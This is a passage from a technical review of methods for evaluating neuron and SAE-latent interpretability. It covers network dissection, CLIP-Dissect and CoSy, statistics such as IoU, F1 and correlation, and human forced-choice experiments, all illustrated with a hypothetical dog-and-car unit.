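A high IoU can also be uninformative. Mu and Andreas applied their method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, counting a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. One neuron had an IoU of 0.586, far higher than the others they show. Its formula required the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to contain none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Most sentence pairs probably satisfy this, and Mu and Andreas call the neuron's function unclear. If a neuron fires on 70% of inputs and a formula holds for 70%, their IoU will be about 0.54 even if the two are independent.

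Beam search can also miss the best formula. "A AND B" may fit a unit well even though neither A nor B ranks among the ten best single concepts, and the search would then never reach it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far existing explanations are from the best possible ones, and develops methods to find the optimum. These methods would show whether a formula has the highest IoU, but the optimal formula for the dog-and-car unit would still leave out the cars.

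### Labelling the whole activation range

Standard dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that this could make a layer look uninterpretable when its lower activations are interpretable, or look interpretable when they are not. They found that changing the threshold changed the labels, making some categories of label more common and others less common.

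Their alternative sorts a unit's non-zero activations into clusters and finds the best formula for each cluster separately. For a cluster from τ₁ to τ₂, the marked region includes only pixels with activations in that range. The IoU calculation is otherwise unchanged.

This works well on the dog-and-car unit, whose activations form three obvious clusters:

| Activation | Images | Best label | IoU | Specificity | Sensitivity |
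|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 120 | Dog | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 60 | Car | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 20 | None that fits | – | – | – |

The cars now get a label of their own. With only the strongest activations, "car" would have had an IoU of zero.

La Rosa and colleagues also recommend reporting several measures together, because longer formulas can inflate the IoU. Two of these measures, *activation coverage* and *detection accuracy*, are specificity and sensitivity measured in pixels within one cluster. For the car cluster, they show that the label is accurate but the unit misses most cars.

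Running a separate search for every cluster takes more computation. La Rosa and colleagues reduce the computation by first estimating each formula's IoU from quantities that are quick to compute, such as the size of the concept's outline. They prove that the estimate never falls below the true value, so the search can skip any formula whose estimate is too low without missing a better one. The informed search in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* also estimates scores first and stops computing exact ones once the estimates fall below the score of the worst formula it has kept.

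### Labels without a fixed list

Logical formulas can combine Broden's concepts but can't add new ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs no labelled images. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list matches the images that most activate a unit, then uses the scores to pick a word for the unit. The list can be any length. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used the 20,000 most common English words and the names of the dataset's classes.

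Kopf and colleagues tested unit labels by generating images from each one. They then calculated how often a generated image activated the unit more strongly than a photograph from a control set did; chance would give 0.5. For 50 units near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, labels from CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95, while those from MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, averaged 0.44. On a vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect's average fell to 0.78. Scores were generally lower in early layers, where concepts are harder to put into words.

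Choosing from a long list of words can thus produce good labels, but MILAN's free-form descriptions were often vague, such as "white areas" or "nothing". Kopf and colleagues note that image generators struggle with such phrases, which probably accounts for some of MILAN's low score. They did not test the original network dissection, so the results do not show whether CLIP-Dissect's labels are better than Broden's. A label can also score highly even if the unit has other triggers. The dog-and-car unit's response to cars would not lower the score for "dog" much, because cars that activate the unit would be rare in the control set.

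CLIP-Dissect was still in use in 2026, when Ji and colleagues chose it as a baseline for the verified descriptions discussed earlier. But it lacks two advantages of pixel labels. Its labels depend on how well another network recognises what an image shows, and it uses one activation per image, so it ignores where in the image the unit fires. Pixel labels would show that a unit like Zeiler and Fergus's grass channel fires on the grass and not on the objects in front of it.

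*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the pixel regions but aims to remove the fixed list of concepts. It also uses logical formulas and clusters of activations, and it reports activation coverage and detection accuracy alongside the IoU. Its experiments include a scene network with two sets of labelled images, one of which has 459 labels. The method still chooses each formula by its IoU, but it does so separately for each cluster, so it could find both the dogs and the cars.

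## Choosing the statistic that compares a unit with a concept

Network dissection ranks labels by IoU, but many other statistics can compare the same activations and labels, and the choice of statistic can affect which label a unit gets. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brought 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and tested 18 statistics, most of which failed at least one basic check.

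### One comparison with interchangeable parts

The framework reduces an evaluation to two lists of numbers with one entry per input. The list *a* holds the unit's activations, and *c* holds the concept labels. A label is usually 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not, but it can also be the share of raters who saw the concept. A statistic *s*(*a*, *c*) turns the two lists into a score. Evaluations then differ only in the statistic, the source of the labels, what one entry represents, and the probe dataset.

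| Evaluation | Statistic | Source of the labels | One entry per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers judge a unit's top images | Specificity | Human raters | Image |
| Network dissection | IoU | Labelled dataset | Pixel |
| CoSy | AUC, difference in mean activation | Prompts for an image generator | Image |
| Language model predicts activations from a description | Correlation | Language model | Token |

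Specificity is popular in human studies because it requires labels only for the inputs on which the unit fires. For the dog-and-car unit, that means labeling 200 images, whereas the other statistics require labels for all 10,000.

The names of these statistics differ between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so their "recall" is what this report calls specificity, and their "precision" is sensitivity. Papers that treat the label as the truth swap the two terms.

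The framework doesn't cover descriptions of a unit's effect on the network's output, or evaluations that compare a description with a reference description written by people. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust these evaluations because many units, including polysemantic ones, may have no single correct description.

### Four statistics, one unit

*F1* is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity:

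F1 = 2 × (inputs with the concept on which the unit fires) / (all firings + all inputs with the concept)

For "dog" on the dog-and-car unit, the IoU is 240/(200 + 500), or 0.34. F1 equals 2 IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two always rank labels in the same order.

*Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree. They agree on the 120 dogs that activate the unit and on the 9,420 non-dog images that don't, so the accuracy is 0.954, compared with 0.95 for a unit that never fires.

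The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it, counting ties as half. The 24% of dogs with an activation of 2.0 beat every other image. The remaining 76% tie with the 9,420 silent images and lose to the 80 active ones. The AUC is therefore

0.24 + 0.76 × ½ × 9,420/9,500 ≈ 0.62

where 0.5 is chance.

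*Correlation* (Pearson's) is

*r* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / (σₐ σ꜀)

where the bars are means and the σs are standard deviations. It comes to 0.45. Correlation takes the size of an activation into account, which helps here because dogs activate the unit more strongly than cars do. If every firing counted as 1, it would be 0.36.

Much of the disagreement comes from the 9,420 images that show no dog and don't activate the unit. Accuracy counts each of them as correct. If the dataset contained another 90,000 such images, accuracy would rise to 0.995, but F1 would not change and correlation would rise only from 0.45 to 0.46.

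AUC would stay at 0.62 too, but when a concept is rare, AUC changes little even if the unit fires on many images without it. Suppose the unit also fired weakly on 500 more images without dogs. Its specificity would fall from 0.60 to 0.17, and F1 would fall to 0.20. AUC would fall only to 0.60, because 500 errors are few compared with 9,500 images without dogs.

### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks. Both start from a unit whose correct concept is known and then damage the labels:

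- The *missing labels test* deletes each of the concept's labels with probability ½. The result imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- The *extra labels test* gives false labels to randomly chosen inputs until the concept has, on average, twice as many labels. The result imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog unit.

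A statistic should give a lower score after either change. They rescale each statistic to run from 0 to 1. A statistic passes if, on each test, the score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both for real units and for simulated ideal ones. They consider passing necessary for a reliable statistic but not sufficient.

On the dog-and-car unit, the expected scores are as follows:

| Statistic | Correct "dog" labels | Half of them deleted | 500 false ones added |
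|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| F1 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy | 0.954 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| AUC | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.558 |
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Specificity can't detect that a label is too broad, and sensitivity can't detect that it is too narrow. Accuracy even improves when correct labels are removed, because the unit didn't activate on most of the dogs, and without their labels this counts as correct. F1 and correlation fall clearly whether the label is too broad or too narrow.

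### Which statistics pass

The real units came from eight settings. Six involved image models:

- the output units of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and a late layer of a ResNet-50;
- the output units and a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes;
- two sets of 112 units trained to detect properties of birds, such as wing colour.

The other two used the outputs of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. The table shows the share of units whose score fell, averaged over the settings.

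| Statistic | Labels deleted | Labels added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Specificity | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |
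| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |

The *precision-recall curve* plots specificity and sensitivity against each other as a threshold varies. A share near 50%, like the 46% for sensitivity, means random deletion raised the score about as often as it lowered it. Oikarinen and colleagues call the AUC in this table "inverse AUC". They also tested the version that treats the unit's firing as the ground truth, and it failed the extra labels test instead.

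The failures mostly come from rare concepts. If a unit fires exactly when its concept is present, in a share γ of inputs, deleting half the concept's labels lowers F1 by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2 whatever γ is. But it lowers accuracy by only γ/2 and AUC by about γ/4. For a concept in one input out of 1,000, accuracy falls by 0.0005 and AUC by even less, so neither change reaches the cutoff of 0.001. That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but with a lower one, both statistics would still fail on rarer concepts. On the bird units, whose concepts all appear in at least 5% of the images, AUC passed both tests.

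The way inputs are sampled can also make a good statistic fail. Many evaluations save labelling effort by using some of a unit's top inputs plus some random ones. With 25 of each, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test. If a concept occurs in one of every 1,000 inputs, doubling its labels adds a label to one more input per 1,000, and 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including one of these extra labels. Weighting the sampled inputs to match their share of the data would avoid the bias.

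Two details weaken the case for F1 and IoU. They pass on average, but on the output units of the scene network, deleting labels lowered their scores for only 57% of units. It lowered the correlation score for more than 97% of units in every setting. The correct concepts for the two late layers were unknown, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the class label with the highest IoU, which gives IoU and F1 an advantage in those layers.

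A second experiment tested whether each statistic scores correct labels higher than wrong ones. It used units whose function is known, mostly output units, in ten settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 and IoU 0.81 each, AUC 0.76 and specificity 0.67.

In the vision transformer, specificity scored 0.999 with 1,000 output units and their 1,000 class names as candidate labels. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader classes, with a unit for each, so that a unit for one breed of dog could also receive a label covering many breeds. Specificity dropped to 0.08, while correlation dropped only to 0.94.

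Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to a unit's activations, a flaw that neither check detects. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird units reduced the score from 0.90 to 0.04, even though the next layer could cancel the change with its biases. Correlation is the better default because it subtracts the mean first, so the added constant doesn't affect it.

Even correlation doesn't reliably reveal a second trigger. Like IoU, it scores "dog" higher than "dog or car" for the dog-and-car unit (0.45 versus 0.39). Of the six statistics applied to this unit, only specificity gives the fuller description a higher score. Oikarinen and colleagues treat polysemanticity as a case of too narrow a label, which the missing labels test should cover. That works if the unit detects all its triggers well, but this unit misses 88% of cars.

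### Generated images as labels

When a description has no labelled examples, an image generator can supply them. Kopf and colleagues used this approach, which they call CoSy, to test CLIP-Dissect and MILAN. Their score in that test was the AUC for telling generated images from control photographs by the unit's activation. CoSy also computes the difference between the unit's mean activations on the two groups, divided by the standard deviation in the control set. Both scores use the unit's activation averaged over each image.

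The method depends on the network responding to generated images much as it does to real ones. Kopf and colleagues checked this on output units, whose classes are known, and found that generated images activated them only slightly more than photographs did. They also compared true labels with random ones for 50 output units in each of four networks. True labels averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

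The choice of statistic changed the outcome of their comparison. INVERT had the best or joint best AUC on five of six networks, but they acknowledge that it has a built-in advantage because it searches labelled data for the concept with the highest AUC. CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT on all four convolutional networks when the methods were scored by the difference in means.

It is easier to tell a true label from a random one than from one that is slightly too narrow. Both of CoSy's statistics fail the missing labels test. A unit that responds to all dogs would probably score as well for "spaniel" as for "dog", because generated images of spaniels would activate it strongly.

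Replacing the statistics with F1 would not solve this, because the labels are incomplete from the start. The control set may contain real images of dogs, which count as images without the concept because the generator did not make them. A statistic affected by missing labels would therefore score a good description too low. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest computing F1 from the source suited to each part, with sensitivity measured on generated images and specificity on real ones.

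CoSy can also mislead for units that are usually inactive, because its AUC formula, as printed, gives no credit for ties. This hardly matters for units whose averaged activations are rarely equal. But if generated images of dogs activated the dog-and-car unit as real ones do, and the 10,000 images served as the control set, the formula would give about 0.24 for "dog", which looks worse than chance. Counting each tie as half would give 0.61.

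### Comparing whole distributions

All these statistics compare a unit with one concept at a time. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead ask how well a unit's activations separate several concepts. Let *f*ᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on inputs of concept *i*, for *k* concepts, and let *M* be the average of these distributions. With *H* for entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the *Jensen–Shannon separability* of the unit is

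*D* = √( [*H*(*M*) − (1/*k*) Σᵢ *H*(*f*ᵢ)] / log₂ *k* )

A unit's score is 0 if its activations are distributed the same way for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. By convention, a unit that is active for only one concept also gets 1. A layer's score is the average over its units.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on it, using five sets of labelled text:

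| Concepts | Base model | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 news topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 6 emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 14 encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 7 kinds of named entity | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

An SAE on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also beat its base model on all five. Among SAEs of the same size, sparser ones scored higher.

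Separability measures how well someone can recover the concept from a unit's activation. This is useful, but it differs from monosemanticity because a unit that responds to two unrelated concepts can still score very high. For the dog-and-car unit, among the images that activate it, every dog gives 2.0 and every car gives 1.0, so its separability for these two classes is a perfect 1. Including the images that don't activate it lowers the score to 0.43. Fereidouni and colleagues nevertheless argue that a unit active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations distinguish them.

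The comparison also favours the SAEs in at least two ways. A latent that fires on only a few inputs, all from one class, gets the maximum score even if those inputs have nothing else in common, and sparse SAEs are likely to have more such latents. The base model's "neurons" are at a disadvantage because, like those in the BERT experiment, they have no activation function. Fereidouni and colleagues do not report scores for random directions or for an SAE with random weights, scores that would show how much of the gap comes from sparsity alone.

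They offer evidence that the score has practical value. Across both models, suppressing one concept did less damage to the others in layers with higher separability (a correlation of 0.77 for methods that dampen activations selectively). The calculation pools base models and SAEs, so part of this correlation may reflect the difference between the two groups.

### When the labels are wrong

A statistic that passes both checks is sensitive to any change in the labels, including annotators' mistakes. If annotators had missed half the dogs at random, the dog-and-car unit's F1 would fall from 0.34 to 0.27, even though the unit and the concept were the same.

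False labels do the most harm when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, a unit detects it perfectly, and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the other images. This adds about 100 false labels to the 10 true ones. The unit's F1 falls from 1 to 0.17 and its correlation from 1 to 0.30, while its specificity stays at 1. For a rare concept, a low F1 can therefore result more from annotation errors than from the unit's own errors.

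Labels from another model raise the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated part of their second experiment with labels from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Correlation's score dropped only from 1.00 to 0.97 on the vision transformer's 1,000 classes. When the 400 broader classes were included, it dropped from 0.94 to 0.70, and the area under the precision-recall curve became the best statistic at 0.75. Imperfect labels lower scores much more when the candidates include both broad and narrow versions of a concept, and they can change which statistic works best.

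Labeling mistakes can also be systematic. If annotators tend to overlook small dogs in the background and the unit doesn't respond to them either, the unit will look more sensitive than it is.

Rechecking only the cases where the unit and the label disagree, as Bricken and colleagues did for DNA, can't uncover mistakes that the two share. For the dog-and-car unit, a recheck should also include a random sample of the 9,420 images where the unit is inactive and the label is "no dog".

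## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit's behaviour

The statistics in the previous section all need a named concept and labels for it. An experimenter can avoid both by showing people examples of inputs that activate a unit and asking them to predict its response to a new input. The experimenter checks their predictions against the unit's actual response, so nobody has to describe the unit or judge whether a description fits.

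### The forced-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the version of this test that later studies adopted. Their units were channels of Inception V1, with each channel's activation averaged over the image. A typical trial works as follows:

1. The participant sees *reference images*. Nine that activate the unit very strongly are on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it very weakly are on the other.
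2. Two new photographs, the *query images*, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant picks the photograph that seems to belong with the strongly activating references, and rates their confidence on a three-point scale.

Someone who guesses every time will be right in 50% of trials. If a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

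*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

which gives *k* = 2*p* − 1. An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 60% of trials.

Asking people to predict a unit's behaviour is a stronger test than asking whether they can see a theme, because a prediction can be wrong. In the BERT experiment, annotators found themes for random directions about as often as for neurons. In the prediction task, a viewer who settles on a theme unrelated to the unit will pick the wrong photograph about half the time. Viewers also don't have to put the theme into words, so a unit that tracks a texture without a name can score as well as one that tracks dogs.

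### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested how much feature visualization, the synthesis of strongly activating images, helps people understand a unit. Natural photographs, included as a simple baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance without any reference images. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

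The second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the presentation. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. In the first experiment, participants were only slightly more accurate on units that looked especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. With so few participants, the experiments could easily have missed modest effects of expertise or unit selection.

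Borowski and colleagues chose query images from the extremes of the activation range because they wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. The 92% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical score.

The photographs may also have had an advantage unrelated to understanding the unit. The query images were photographs too, so participants could match them to the references by anything that tends to appear alongside what activates the unit. For example, if the top photographs for Zeiler and Fergus's grass channel all contained horses, a participant who believed that horses activate the channel would still choose correctly whenever the strongly activating query showed a horse on grass.

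### Hiding part of the image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that separates what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels hidden. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who thought the grass channel detected horses would wrongly choose the copy with the horse visible and the grass hidden.

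The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two of the authors, who served as experts. Each worker saw one kind of reference:

- synthetic images;
- photographs;
- a mixture of the two;
- photographs in which everything except the most important patch was blurred;
- none at all.

The results look quite different from those of the earlier task:

| References | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two partly hidden copies (2021) |
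|---|---|---|
| None | Close to chance | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

The mixed and blurred references also gave 66–67%. Synthetic images were not significantly better than any of the alternatives, even though they are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs also lost their 10-point lead. The move from a laboratory to a crowdsourcing site probably doesn't explain this, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task online with some of the original units, and photographs again gave better results. A more likely reason is that whole scenes help people match photographs but reveal little about which part of a scene matters, though the experiments did not test this directly.

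Even without references, participants did better than chance, presumably because hiding the main object in a picture usually lowers a unit's activation more than hiding a patch of sky. References raised accuracy by only about eight percentage points. By the formula above, participants knew the answer in about 20% of trials without references and 36% with synthetic ones. People therefore learn only a little about what drives a unit from seeing nine extreme images.

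The task tests whether people know which region matters, but not whether they know which property of that region matters. A participant could choose correctly every time without knowing whether the unit responds to the grass's colour or its texture.

### Nine models, 767 units

All of this concerned a single network from 2014. One might expect larger or better-trained networks to have clearer units, since a network with more units has less need to make several properties share one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by running the original forced-choice task on nine image models:

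| Comparison | Models |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From GoogLeNet, another name for Inception V1 (6.8 million), to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ViT-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B with about 1 million images, and CLIP versions of both with 400 million |
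| Robustness | ResNet-50 with and without training against *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to mislead a network |

The main comparison used 84 units from each model, drawn at random by choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. Thirty different people saw each unit. Including the harder conditions described below, the experiments covered 767 units and produced 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. The checks excluded people who missed more than one of five obvious trials, finished implausibly fast or took part twice.

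With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Models that classified images more accurately were no easier to predict, and neither were models whose decisions resembled people's more closely.

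Zimmermann and colleagues compared photographs with synthetic images in seven models, and in all seven the photographs were better at helping people predict a unit's behaviour. They left out the two transformers because they found no sound way to make synthetic images for them. Training ResNet-50 against adversarial examples made its synthetic images more useful, but photographs remained far better.

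A model's average can hide differences between its layers. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly easier to predict than those in earlier layers, while the same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker trends. More data may have made units in some layers easier to predict and those in others harder.

The absence of an overall gain is convincing for the range they tested. However, they chose the number of units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice, so they could have missed a gain of two or three points. Their largest model also had only 89 million parameters, so the result is not direct evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

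### Queries from lower in the activation range

In the main comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues took the query images from the two ends of each unit's activation range. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, they repeated the test with less extreme queries and the same reference images. They took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and moved the weakly activating query up from the bottom of the range.

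In a dataset of 1 million images, 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply even at this first step, and it fell further at the lower percentiles. With synthetic references, it was close to chance at the 99th percentile. People who have seen a unit's top images can therefore recognise other top images, but they understand much less about the unit's behaviour on ordinary images.

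Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy, and the drop in a unit's accuracy depended little on its initial accuracy. Top images may therefore be a poor guide to which units to study, though measurement error probably contributes to this result. If 24 of a unit's 30 answers are correct, a 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 63% to 90%, so some units that looked easy in the first test were probably average units that scored well by chance.

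### Whether the harder task is fair

Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the task would be unfair if a unit responded to different things in the references and the harder queries. This could happen if a histogram of the unit's activations had a main peak and a separate small peak at the top, and the unit responded to something different in each. The references would then come from the small peak and the queries from the main one, so nobody could be expected to predict the second from the first. However, they report that the histograms of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units have a single peak and taper off smoothly. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore expect a unit to behave similarly for the harder and easy queries, since both belong to the same peak.

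The dog-and-car unit shows what happens when the condition fails. Its activations take only the values 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, so its histogram has several peaks. The strongest references are all dogs. Sorted by activation, the images fall into these positions:

| Percentile | Activation | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8 to 100 | 2.0 | Dogs |
| 98.2 to 98.8 | 1.0 | Cars |
| 98.0 to 98.2 | 0.5 | Unrelated things |
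| Below 98.0 | 0 | Everything else, including 380 dogs |

At the 99th percentile, the query is another dog and the task is easy. At the 95th and 85th, both queries have an activation of 0, so neither answer is right. Choosing fixed percentiles would skip the cars. Such ties were less of a problem for Zimmermann and colleagues, because many of their units could take negative values. But the harder task would also have no right answer for most SAE latents, which are inactive on nearly all inputs.

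To include the cars, the strong query would have to come from around the 98.5th percentile. A participant who had seen only dogs would then have to choose between a car and an inactive image. They would guess in most trials and choose wrongly in the 3.9% where the inactive image shows a dog, so their accuracy would be about 48%. This trial is unfair by the argument about peaks, but it is the only one that would reveal that the references left out cars.

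The opposite inference, from a single peak to a single behaviour, is no safer. Suppose the same 200 images activate the unit, but with a wider range of activations:

| Activation | Dogs | Cars | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 380 | 440 | 8,980 | 9,800 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 105 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

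This histogram has one peak and tapers off smoothly, like those of the 15 GoogLeNet units. The nine strongest images still show only dogs, but about a third of the images near the 99th percentile now show a car. A unit may therefore do two things even if its histogram lacks the separate peak that would have been a sign of this. The evidence is also indirect, since the 15 units came from GoogLeNet and the harder tasks used two other networks.

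The harder task is a fair test of how much a unit's top images reveal about its general behaviour, whatever the histogram looks like, because a change of theme further down is one way top images mislead. But it can be an unfair test of whether people can understand the unit at all, even when the histogram has a single peak, because participants never see examples from the level they have to predict.

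Zimmermann and colleagues could have helped to separate these questions by adding a condition that took the references from the same level as the queries. For the original dog-and-car unit, taking both from the cars' level would raise accuracy from about 48% to about 98%, which would show that the theme had changed. If accuracy stayed low with matching references, the unit would be hard to read at that level, perhaps because its trigger is faint or the two queries' activations are too similar.

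### What a two-way choice can show

A high score in the standard task means that people can recognise what a unit's extreme inputs have in common, but the unit may still not be monosemantic. For the dog-and-car unit, both the references and the strong query would show dogs. Participants would have to guess only in the 3.9% of trials where the weak query showed an inactive dog, so they would score about 98%.

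Showing both triggers would lower the score only slightly. If cars activated the unit as strongly as dogs, a typical set of nine references would contain about six dogs and three cars. A participant could match a query of either kind and would be unsure only in the 8.4% of trials where the weak query showed an inactive dog or an inactive car, so the unit would still score about 96%. The task measures whether a unit is predictable from examples, which a unit with two clear triggers can be.

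Low scores are ambiguous for a different reason. A unit may track one visual property so subtle that people overlook it in small pictures. Participants will then do no better than chance, even though the unit is monosemantic in the broader sense, which doesn't require a property people can recognise.

Chance is also a weak baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues compared people's accuracy on units with guessing, but not with their accuracy on random directions in the same layers. Given the BERT result, we can't assume that people would do worse on random directions. The rotation test suggests that they would in some convolutional layers, but the 80% accuracy alone doesn't establish this. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that better-than-chance scores make studying individual units seem reasonable but don't rule out that networks encode information in combinations of units.

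### A dataset of human responses

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They therefore published their results as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI), so that others could develop automatic measures of interpretability and check them against human responses. It contains each participant's choice, confidence and reaction time, together with the images they saw. The main part consists of the 76,000 responses that passed all checks, and the rejected ones are available separately.

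They also tested two simple predictors of people's accuracy. One was how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image, on the theory that people more easily spot a trigger in one place. The other was sparsity, measured both as the share of positions in an image where the unit is inactive and as the share of images on which it is inactive everywhere. Neither had a meaningful relationship with accuracy. In these image models, at least, units that fired rarely were no easier to predict than units that fired often. This matters because researchers often train SAEs to have sparse latents in the hope of making them interpretable. The next section covers an automatic substitute for the task that does better than these two predictors.

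### Rating neurons and latents in a language model

Bricken and colleagues used ratings instead of predictions in the blinded comparison of neurons and SAE latents that the first section described. The only rater, one of the authors, formed a single interpretation of each unit from its activations across the whole range and from the tokens it made more likely as the next word. He then scored each slice of the activation range against that interpretation. The points break down as follows:

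| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the most active tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, are their effects clearly separate in size from the others'? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the question about effect sizes applies only if some of the tokens don't fit. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Slices with higher activations also fitted their interpretations better than slices with lower ones.

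"Specific" here means that the interpretation is narrow, not that the concept is usually present when the unit fires. This makes the rubric a weak test of monosemanticity. If a rater interpreted the dog-and-car unit as responding to "dogs or cars", the slices at 2.0 and 1.0 would both fit perfectly. The unit would lose at most the three points for a specific interpretation, and perhaps some for confidence, because of its second trigger.

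The median of 12 describes only 89% of the SAE's 4,096 latents, because the sample left out 168 that never fired and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues regard the very rare ones as artefacts of training, which is a reasonable ground for excluding them.

They also trained an SAE on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. Some of its latents scored 0, like most neurons, but others formed a group that scored above 0. Many of the copy's latents fire on a single token, a pattern that is easy to recognise and can occur without training. This group scored lower than the original latents, but partly because the copy's latents have no sensible effect on the output and so get no points on that part of the rubric. This control supports the claim that training gives latents structure beyond what is in the data. It also shows that an interpretable latent is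 not by itself evidence that the network learned anything.

The experiment had only one rater, so it can't show how much another person would have agreed. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because neurons in this network fire on far more tokens than latents do, and someone familiar with both could often have guessed which was which. The gap between 0 and 12 is too large for small biases to explain, but the exact numbers depend on one person's standards.

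### Rater studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have used more raters, mainly to validate something other than the units themselves. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 218 crowd workers to check whether computed scores match human judgement. SemanticLens describes each neuron by passing its top-activating image patches through a second model such as CLIP. The scores measure how similar two neurons are, how clear a neuron's theme is and how many distinct themes it has. Their correlations with people's judgements were above 0.74.

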